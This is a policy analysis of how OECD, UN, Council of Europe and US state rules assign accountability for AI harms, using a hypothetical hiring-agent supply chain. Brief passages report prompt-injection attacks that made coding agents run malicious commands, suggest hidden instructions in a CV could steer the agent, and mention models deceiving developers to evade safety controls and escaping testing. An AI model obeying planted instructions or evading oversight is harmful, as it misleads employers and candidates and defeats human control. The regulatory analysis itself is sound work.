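The Due Diligence Guidance covers companies in much more detail than the Recommendation does. According to the OECD, all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the Guidance. It applies the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a general code of responsible business conduct, to the whole AI value chain. Smaller firms should follow it too, in proportion to their size and involvement in any harm.

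The OECD sorts companies by activity into three groups: those that supply inputs, those that design, build, release or operate AI systems, and those that use them. Suppliers include data providers, cloud companies and investors. A company can belong to more than one group.

All the groups should follow the same six steps. They should build responsible conduct into their policies and management, identify and assess harms, stop or reduce those harms, track the results, report publicly on what they have done, and help to put right any harm they caused or contributed to. The practical suggestions differ from group to group.

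| Company | Group | Some of the guidance's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| A, the model developer | Designs, builds, releases or operates AI | Review the quality of training data, release the system gradually, refuse customers who pose a significant risk of misuse |
| B, the agent's maker | Designs, builds, releases or operates AI | Keep a register of its AI systems, monitor the agent in use, let people report problems and appeal its outputs |
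| C, the employer | User | List its uses of AI, ask B about risks and safeguards, consult workers |
| D, the tool supplier | Supplier, though the fit is loose | Find out what kinds of AI its customers develop, question those whose work looks high-risk |

D fits only loosely as a supplier because the guidance describes suppliers as providing inputs for *developing* AI, while B's agent calls D's service after the agent has gone on sale. The list of suppliers probably covers D anyway, since it is broad and includes providers of data and business software.

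It is unclear whether the older term "AI actor" covers C. The guidance uses the term for companies in the lifecycle and treats suppliers and users as outside it. But the Recommendation's definition includes organisations that "operate AI", and an employer like C that runs a hiring agent every day seems to do that. On the narrower reading, Principle 1.5 doesn't make C accountable. The guidance still applies to C, because it covers users as well as AI actors.

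What a company should do about a harm depends on its involvement. A company that *causes* a harm should stop it and provide a remedy. One that *contributes* to a harm should end its contribution and remedy its share. One that is *directly linked* to a harm through a business relationship should use its influence over the other business.

In one of the guidance's examples, a company sells worker-monitoring software to a customer previously fined for unlawful union-busting, and the customer uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributed to the harm, because the product's intended use was likely to cause it, the design lacked safeguards, and the customer's record was a warning sign. In a second version, a university obtains the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff with it. Here the seller did not contribute substantially to the harm, because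 it had no reason to expect the university to use the software this way.

The product is the same in both versions, so the difference comes from what the seller knew about its customer and the planned use. In that respect the guidance is actor-centred. Under the AI Act, by contrast, B has a provider's duties whether its customer is a careful employer or one with a bad reputation.

The approach also gives a fuller answer than the AI Act when D's service returns the wrong record and the agent rejects a qualified candidate. Under the guidance, D probably contributed by supplying the record, B by building an agent that relied on it unchecked, and C by acting on the result. Each company whose contribution was more than minor would owe the candidate part of the remedy. If A's model worked properly, A would be at most directly linked to the harm. A company's category can change. One that keeps buying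 from a harmful supplier and does nothing about it may in time become a contributor.

Influence over other companies is the weaker part of the scheme. A seller can withhold updates or customer support from a user who causes harm, and a buyer can write conditions into its contracts. The guidance also advises companies to concentrate on "control points", the few businesses on which many others depend, and gives foundation models as an example. A is one of these businesses, but the OECD admits that companies may find it difficult or impossible to stop using developers of general-purpose AI, so B has little leverage over A.

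*New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a response by the civil society network OECD Watch, calls the final guidance disappointing because it fails to identify AI's many human and environmental risks. The guidance gives examples of high-risk uses, including CV-sorting software, but leaves each company to choose its own priorities so that the text won't go out of date. This makes it easier for a company to overlook a risk it would rather not discuss. OECD Watch still considers the guidance a useful resource.

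### What a non-binding text can do

An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment. Adhering governments should do their best to implement it, but a court cannot fine B for breaching Principle 1.5. The Due Diligence Guidance is also voluntary. It warns companies not to treat it as a blueprint for legal compliance and puts obeying domestic law first. It gains practical influence when, for instance, legislators copy a definition or C makes the six steps a condition of its contract with B. The OECD says governments are increasingly writing due diligence expectations from its Guidelines into law.

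Any person or organisation can also complain about a company to a National Contact Point. Governments that adhere to the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises set up these offices to promote the Guidelines and handle cases about them. Australia's office, AusNCP, for example, presents the new AI guidance to businesses in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). A complaint can go to the contact point in a country where the company is based or operates, even if the harm happened elsewhere. It has to concern the Guidelines rather than the AI Recommendation, but the office can use the AI guidance when deciding what the company should have done.

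The rejected candidate could therefore bring a case against B or C without first showing that either was a "provider" or "deployer". D might be harder to reach if it is a small domestic firm, although the Guidelines deliberately do not define "multinational" precisely. The contact point can offer mediation or conciliation, and at the end it must publish a final statement, which may include recommendations. It cannot order compensation, so the candidate gets a remedy this way only if the company agrees to provide one.

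## Whom do UN and Council of Europe texts hold responsible?

The OECD addresses companies directly, though it can only advise them. The United Nations and the Council of Europe write mainly for governments. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. A treaty binds the states that join it, so a company such as B normally has a duty only once a state puts an international commitment into domestic law.

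### The UN's texts on civilian AI

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. Mishra (2024) reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that the United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states co-sponsored the text. That September, an expert advisory body appointed by the Secretary-General published *Governing AI for Humanity*, and governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had already issued its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. None of these four texts is legally binding.

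| Text | Addressee | Object | Typical verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | Member states, then other "stakeholders" | Non-military AI systems, from design to decommissioning | Encourages, calls upon |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | The UN and its member states | International institutions for AI | Recommends |
| Global Digital Compact | The governments themselves, with some appeals to companies | Digital technology, including AI | Commit, call on |
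| UNESCO Recommendation | Member states and "AI actors" | The ethics of AI systems throughout their life cycle | Should, occasionally must |

In the resolution, as IISD quotes it, the Assembly encourages states and stakeholders to "develop and support regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks", which is a request to make rules. It comes closer to setting a rule itself when it calls on states and, where applicable, others to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. That passage would cover C if C could not run its hiring agent without discriminating, but C could ignore it without breaking international law.

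The Assembly asks businesses to obey the laws that apply to them and to follow the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, which date from 2011, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, while companies have a "responsibility" to respect human rights. The drafters chose that word to avoid implying a legal duty. Similarly, in the Global Digital Compact, governments commit themselves to various steps and call on technology companies to check how their products affect human rights.

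*Governing AI for Humanity* is mostly about institutions. The advisory body's proposals included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and a small AI office within the UN. It considered an international agency with powers of its own but did not recommend one at that stage. Even if governments had accepted every proposal, nobody at the UN could have ordered A to change its model.

### UNESCO's rule about persons

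UNESCO's member states dealt most directly with the possibility of blaming an AI system. Under their Recommendation, governments drafting AI laws should take into account that ultimate responsibility and accountability "must always lie with natural or legal persons", and that AI systems should not receive legal personality. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by contrast, leaves the question of legal personality open.

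This would stop B or C from arguing that the agent itself was to blame for rejecting a qualified candidate, but it would not settle which of them was to blame. UNESCO takes a position close to the OECD's, that liability should be attributable to AI actors according to their role in the system's life cycle. UNESCO's definition of an AI actor is wider, though, and expressly includes end users, so it clearly covers C. It may even cover the individual recruiter who works with the agent, which seems harsh if C bought the agent and B designed it.

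The rule is also addressed to legislators. A court could cite it when interpreting an unclear statute, but a rejected candidate could not sue B for breaching it.

### What the UN's newer bodies have published

The General Assembly created both the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. In July 2026 the United Nations published the panel's first work, *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, which describes agentic AI as "a governance step change".

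The panel reasons that governments built their oversight institutions for static models and for software with a person in the loop, while agents can act in the world and cause loss without any identifiable person in the loop. It concludes that frameworks for liability, oversight and incident reporting need to account for "attribution and operational control".

Attribution roughly means tracing an act to whoever is behind it, and operational control means being able to direct or stop the agent. An act may be attributed to one party while another controls the agent. C's contract with B shows who made the hiring agent and who uses it, but A may be able to update the underlying model, C sets the permissions, and D can change the records the agent relies on. The panel also reports that attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions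 in material the agents read. An applicant could hide instructions in a CV in the same way. If this worked, the applicant would have steered the agent, even though B built it and C let it act on what it read.

The panel is more specific about human oversight. It finds that having a person check every step, or only the finished work, does not guarantee better results. It would assign people to tasks that involve high uncertainty, context or ethical judgement, or that nobody can yet verify automatically. For C, that suggests having recruiters spend their time on unusual careers and borderline cases instead of approving every rejection, because a recruiter who clicks through hundreds of rejections a day has very little control over them but is easy to blame.

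The panel's findings also show a weakness in relying on states to bind companies. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Most governments therefore have no company like A on their territory. The panel adds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. A state that passes a law applying to A may therefore be unable to tell whether A is complying.

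The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with accountability among its topics. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, and recurring themes included unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children. The co-chairs' summary records the discussion and creates no obligations for states or companies.

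### Accountability and autonomous weapons

The General Assembly's resolution leaves out military AI, which states discuss under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed a guiding principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

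A group of government experts has since tried to build rules around that principle. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's negotiating draft as of that December, states that humanitarian law "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". Under the draft, states must ensure individual accountability, including by operating these weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They should also train personnel and provide interfaces that people can understand.

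UNESCO's text allows responsibility to rest with a company. The weapons draft requires states to hold individuals accountable as well, because the laws of war already allow courts to punish a commander personally. The draft does not name manufacturers among those who remain responsible. A company that builds an autonomous weapon would mostly encounter these rules through the government that licenses or buys the weapon.

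The experts' draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system by its capability: it can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to a United Nations automatic transcript of the group's last day, the chair recorded that neither the purpose for which a system was designed nor its primary function determines whether it fits the description. An arms maker therefore could not take a weapon outside the description by advertising it as human-operated. The EU AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach to hiring software, where much depends on what the provider says its product is for.

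EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In another United Nations transcript, from the closing negotiations, Peru welcomed the draft report's recognition that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. At a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

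States also disagreed about what the report required of them. Before its adoption, Türkiye put on record that "must", the strongest verb in the text, reflects obligations a state already has and creates no new ones.

The treaty's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do next. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, because decisions need consensus and major military powers, including the United States and Russia, were opposed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Instead, the experts have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

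Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law is enough. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that other states want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, which arise because the law places obligations on people and states but not on machines. For example, if an autonomous weapon destroyed a bus full of civilians and no commander intended or foresaw it, the commander might lack the state of mind that a war crime requires. The state might still owe reparations, but no individual would be guilty, so ruling out the machine's responsibility does not ensure that a person will be legally responsible.

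### The Council of Europe's treaty on activities

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. States outside Europe can also join. The convention sets out what "each Party", meaning a state or the EU, "shall" do. Under Article 9, for instance, each Party must adopt or maintain measures to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

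The Convention regulates "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with those values. Its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, but it does not require the system itself to comply. It covers what people and organisations do with AI, from planning and design to retirement, regardless of a company's size or spending.

Covering activities within an AI system's lifecycle has some advantages over regulating products or firms. A police force that builds a tool for itself carries out such activities even though it never sells anything, whereas the EU AI Act reaches it only through its special rule on systems built for the maker's own use. Activities also continue after a sale. If C connects the hiring agent to a new source of background information eight months after buying it, that step is an activity within the lifecycle. Under the AI Act, it matters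 mainly if it departs from B's instructions or amounts to a substantial modification. D, which the Act gives no role of its own, plausibly takes part in the agent's operation every time its service returns a record.

However, "activities" is a much less precise term than "providers" and "deployers". Several companies can take part in the same activity, and the Convention does not divide the responsibilities among them. It does not specify whether D has to check its records, and a regulator could not fine D under the Convention alone. Each state has to write the rule that sets D's duty and allows a fine.

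The Convention's requirements for states depend on who carries out the activity. Article 3(1)(a) requires states to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on those authorities' behalf. If a city council uses B's agent to recruit staff, the treaty's principles apply whether the council runs the recruitment itself or hires a contractor to do it. For other private actors, such as a retailer using the agent to recruit staff, Article 3(1)(b) only requires states to "address risks and impacts". A state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these actors or take other appropriate measures, and it must declare which it has chosen.

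The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the three declarations made so far:

- Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors.
- The EU will apply them through the AI Act, while noting that other EU laws may also contribute.
- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not describe.

The EU's choice is convenient because it already has the legislation, but it brings the AI Act's limits into the treaty. The declaration refers to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, which describes B and C well but barely describes D. The Act's duties for hiring software don't start until December 2027. Until then, an EU candidate rejected by a private employer's agent would depend largely on those other laws, such as data protection and equality law.

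States can also leave out activities that protect national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

None of these obligations is in force yet. By late October 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. According to an online encyclopaedia entry, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify it, including three member states.

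## Should rules for the most advanced AI be triggered by the model or by its developer?

The Council of Europe's treaty lets each state decide how its rules apply to private companies. Rules for the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models, have usually been triggered by the model. A developer comes under them once it trains a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in July 2025 that the rules should instead depend on the developer, for example on how much it spends on research. SB 53, the California law that succeeded the vetoed SB 1047, has criteria for both the model and the company. Its compute threshold leaves a gap, because Anthropic, one of the leading developers, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it released that year fell below it.

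### Why training compute can mislead

Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a stand-in for the harm it could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often need stand-ins but think this one is poor. No research had found that models above 10²⁶ operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended that threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

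Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the month of the veto. OpenAI had trained the model to work through a problem before answering, and it did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and coding. The far smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models at those tasks, but almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to cover it. Such models do better with more computing power and time for each answer, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. Nearly every other frontier developer soon adopted the method.

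Training compute is also harder to count than it sounds. Developers once spent about 99% of it on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% of the total, and many expected that share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a statute would have to answer:

- Does the total include the computing that produced artificial training data?
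- If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a covered model discovers a far more efficient design, do the rules cover a new model with that design, even if training it took few operations?

Two states could set the same threshold and still answer these questions differently, so a model might count as a frontier model in only one of them. Developers would also have a reason to keep their training runs just below the threshold.

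A fixed threshold can be too broad as well as too narrow. As training runs grow, more and more ordinary models will cross it, and regulators will have to use scarce expertise on them.

A legislature could base the trigger on a dangerous property itself, such as a strong tendency to deceive, rather than on a proxy. But experts disagree about how to measure such properties, and they may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Developers would also have a reason not to look for these properties, because finding one would bring them under regulation.

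### Risks outside any single model

Some risks come from how a company runs its business. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer fails to protect a powerful training method, and a foreign adversary steals it to build its own models. In another, the developer doesn't vet its staff properly, and an employee sabotages its safety systems. Testing each model before release would not prevent either of these.

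Other risks come from models working together. A company might have one model that is very capable of acting autonomously but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone. Hundreds of small models running in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large model, even though none of them comes near the compute threshold.

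These examples make a good case for company-wide duties. They are weaker evidence about what the trigger should be, because a model's training compute can also trigger company-wide duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this combination could be a sensible intermediate step. Only the example of the group of small models clearly counts against a compute trigger, since a company could build such a group without ever training a large model.

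### Why they don't start from uses

A use-based rule would avoid arguments about compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would put the burden on the wrong people. If a model learns during training to deceive, an employer who later uses it will rarely be able to tell. Legislators would also have to predict the important uses of a general-purpose technology before anyone has invented them.

They use Texas's HB 1709 to show how broadly such a rule can apply. They accept that its risk management plans and impact assessments could be reasonable when an AI system decides on a loan or an insurance claim. But its broad notion of a "decision" covered many small choices made along the way, so an employer that used a language model to draft a job description might have needed an assessment for that too. Legislators had proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states.

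They also worry about how these duties would affect companies' adoption of AI. A company facing them would probably leave decisions about AI to senior managers, but the researcher Jeffrey Ding has found that general-purpose technologies usually spread better through decentralised experiments.

Criticism of HB 1709's broad wording is fair, but it doesn't show that use-based rules are unnecessary. If B's agent unfairly rejects older applicants, a law that covers A because of its research budget does little to protect them. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the new risks of frontier AI and leave open whether some uses need separate rules.

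### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect their sample threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. Legislators without technical training could also follow changes in that group more easily. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let regulators concentrate on five to ten American firms, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count.

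Their approach also avoids the need to define a "new" model, which is hard because developers constantly retrain, adapt and combine their models. Instead of filing a safety report for each new model, a covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in any model it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or a serious risk of severe harm.

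The spending threshold may also become outdated, and sooner than they expect. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The later figure is equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 total. At that rate, Anthropic would meet the sample trigger even if it spent only slightly more than a fortieth of the money on research. In 2023 it may have fallen outside the trigger, although it was already building leading models. If costs keep rising, a $1 billion threshold will soon cover companies well behind the frontier.

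The sample rule also depends partly on a description of the technology. Spending counts only if it goes towards models trained on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of reasoning comparable to typical human thought. A company could argue that some of its research has a narrower aim. Legislators would therefore still have to define a kind of model, but the definition would matter less than it does under SB 1047.

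Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections. One is that a developer could split its research among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already deal with this kind of evasion. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners responsible for its debts, labour law can treat closely connected firms as a single employer, and banking rules look at who controls a group. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt would be easy to notice. This answer is convincing, but their sample wording mentions only "an individual or entity" and would be safer if it expressly added up the spending of related companies, as SB 53 does for revenue.

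The other objection is that smaller developers may become dangerous. If cheap models could one day help people make biological weapons, a rule that covers only the biggest spenders would miss many of the companies building such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks and need rules. They admit they have no very good answer for smaller developers. They suggest a separate scheme if there are few enough of them, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are too many.

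California's legislators left the same problem for later. SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

### The case for counting operations

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) defends compute thresholds on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, so it can tell early whether the rules will apply, and authorities can measure and verify it afterwards. Lawmakers could also use a model's parameter count or the size of its training data, but training compute follows performance most closely and is difficult to manipulate.

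The paper also acknowledges that a rule built on proxies can drift from its purpose, and that a measure can stop being useful once people have a reason to aim for a particular value. More efficient algorithms add to the problem by letting developers build highly capable models with fewer operations. A legislature can respond by adding a test of capability or by letting an agency update the threshold.

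President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, considered both a model's potential dangers and the computing power used to train it. It broadly described models that could pose serious risks, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, and told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, the threshold was 10²⁶ training operations in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for biology was a thousand times lower, which shows that a compute threshold can take some account of the type of danger.

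Bullock and colleagues are right that compute is easier to measure than risk, but o1 makes their claim about performance less certain. A spending trigger also has measurement problems, because a company can use the same chips to run experiments and serve customers on the same day. But a company cannot escape a spending trigger merely by training each model more efficiently.

### How the definitions changed

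Bullock and colleagues quote two quite different definitions of a covered model from SB 1047. Under the version that the California Senate passed in May 2024, a model was covered if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or if its developer used enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that many operations in 2024. The second test would have covered powerful models that needed fewer operations.

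The final version dropped the performance test, which had guarded against missing efficient models, and added the $100 million minimum cost, which kept cheap models from being covered. A model had to meet both the minimum cost and the compute threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum.

The final bill would also have covered some companies that adapted another developer's model. If that model was already covered, a company would have created a new covered model by training it further with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A modest adjustment for hiring would have fallen far below those thresholds.

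SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses three linked definitions, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out:

1. A *frontier model* is a foundation model, meaning a broadly capable model that others can build on, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. A *frontier developer* has trained a frontier model or started to train one.
3. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

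The law resolves some of the counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results. If A used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and another 3 × 10²⁵ in later training, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would qualify. The definition doesn't mention artificial training data or work repeated after a failed run.

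A July 2025 California State Assembly analysis describes amendments to the bill that kept the compute test and added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups. Legislators later raised the threshold to $500 million. According to another Assembly analysis, they also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered.

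New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed in 2025 covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. They later amended it to use California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

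These laws therefore only partly moved the trigger from the model to the developer. SB 53 does impose heavier duties on companies with higher revenue, but only if they have trained or started training a model above 10²⁶ operations. A company with $10 billion in revenue but no such model has no duties as a frontier developer, while a start-up with such a model has the lighter duties.

SB 53 also covers fewer kinds of organisation than SB 1047. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 1047 placed obligations on companies that supply computing power and on auditors as well as on model developers, whereas SB 53 and RAISE bind only model developers. In the hiring example, A might therefore have duties under SB 53, but C and D would have none. B would have none either if it only fine-tuned A's model, because a company is a frontier developer only if its own use of compute passes the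 threshold.

### A Claude model below the threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the article as saying that many used "considerably less", and reports a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The figure therefore seems to be roughly the total that SB 53 counts.

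Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if even one of its models passed the threshold, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model, with no time limit. Kaplan's "most" is consistent with one having passed it. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic would have the duties of a large frontier developer, since its revenue is also far above $500 million.

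The company would still have to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year, as a summary in the National Law Review explains;
- send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of frontier models;
- report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

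According to another National Law Review summary, a catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

Several SB 53 duties would not apply to a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report before releasing it, though the company publishes safety documents for its models anyway. Anthropic's framework would not have to cover the model either. If the model deceived Anthropic to get around its safety controls, the company would not have to report the incident on the ground of deception, because that ground covers only frontier models.

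The following table applies the tests to company A. Suppose A once spent $150 million on compute to train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has $5 billion in revenue, spends $3 billion a year on research, and now releases a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train but outperforms every model from 2024.

| Rule | Does it cover A? | Does it cover the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Yes | Yes, through the performance test |
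| SB 1047, final version | Yes, because of the older model | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, as a large frontier developer | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Yes, because of its spending | Yes, if the duties extend to all of A's models |

The new model would also be well above the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities.

Kaplan's figures support Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of compute thresholds, since some frontier models can now fall below the threshold. They also show how hard it is for outsiders to check compliance. Nesov had guessed that one line of Claude models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and he revised his estimate after the article. A regulator could demand the actual number, but researchers and journalists would have to rely on what the company chose to publish.

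A compute threshold could still identify the most advanced models if legislators lowered it often enough. Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 let developers get the same results with about a third of the compute. If so, a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now need 10²⁶, which is still a very large training run.

California has a procedure for reviewing its threshold, though it is slower than letting an agency set the number. The California Department of Technology must review all three definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The Claude figures are a good reason to recommend a lower number or a performance test like the one in the May 2024 bill. Because SB 53's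 heaviest duties depend on revenue, a lower compute threshold could cover more of the large companies' models without imposing those duties on start-ups.

### Newer proposals

Kaplan's article discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The proposal is voluntary, but a legislature could borrow the idea. Loss measures a result of training rather than the computing used, so a limit based on it would still cover a capable model trained more efficiently. But pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the technique behind much of o1's improvement,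 and Kaplan considers it an incomplete basis for a limit.

Support for stronger rules has grown in California. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen the law after OpenAI's own models escaped from testing. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. If "all" includes firms such as B, these standards would depend on neither compute nor revenue. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

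A bill from the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker takes up that last idea. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI labs could devote to recursive self-improvement. An independent body would verify their monthly safety reports, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. The trigger is actor-centred because it depends on a company's pace relative to its rivals. A ranking always includes the leaders, so it goes out of date less easily than a fixed number, but the sixth-fastest lab could become the fifth, and so be covered, without changing anything itself.

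*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers some support for regulating research computing across a whole company. The evaluator METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli calculates that the share falls below half once he accounts for the growth in computing for experiments, and concludes that this favours rules restricting such computing. His result comes from a model of how labour and computing combine, so it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement. If he is right, however, a limit on each model's training run would miss an important cause of progress, because researchers also use computing for experiments that never become products.

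Congress could replace some of the state tests with its own. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating there. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that passage. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would depend on the danger of the particular model, regardless of its developer's size. Even a federal law that left SB 53 in place could affect it, because the California Department of Technology must align its recommendations with federal definitions as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

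The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is more clearly artifact-centred. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait. It would also pause advanced AI development. A ban on a kind of system applies to small developers as well as large ones, which avoids the gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan admit in their proposal. But their objection to triggers that name dangerous properties applies here, because someone has to decide whether a model has a forbidden trait, and its developer would have good reason not to find out.

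Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would regulate how a company does its research. An inspector would therefore need to know how much of that research people still direct, and no test of the finished model could show this.

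## How do other national laws divide duties among developers, service providers and users?

Unlike the frontier laws, laws on everyday uses of AI have to divide duties between B, which built the agent, and C, the employer using it. They differ most in how they treat C. South Korea's government treats C as a customer who needs protection, while Colorado's legislators require C to explain a rejection and give the candidate a chance to have it reconsidered.

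### South Korea: the employer as a protected customer

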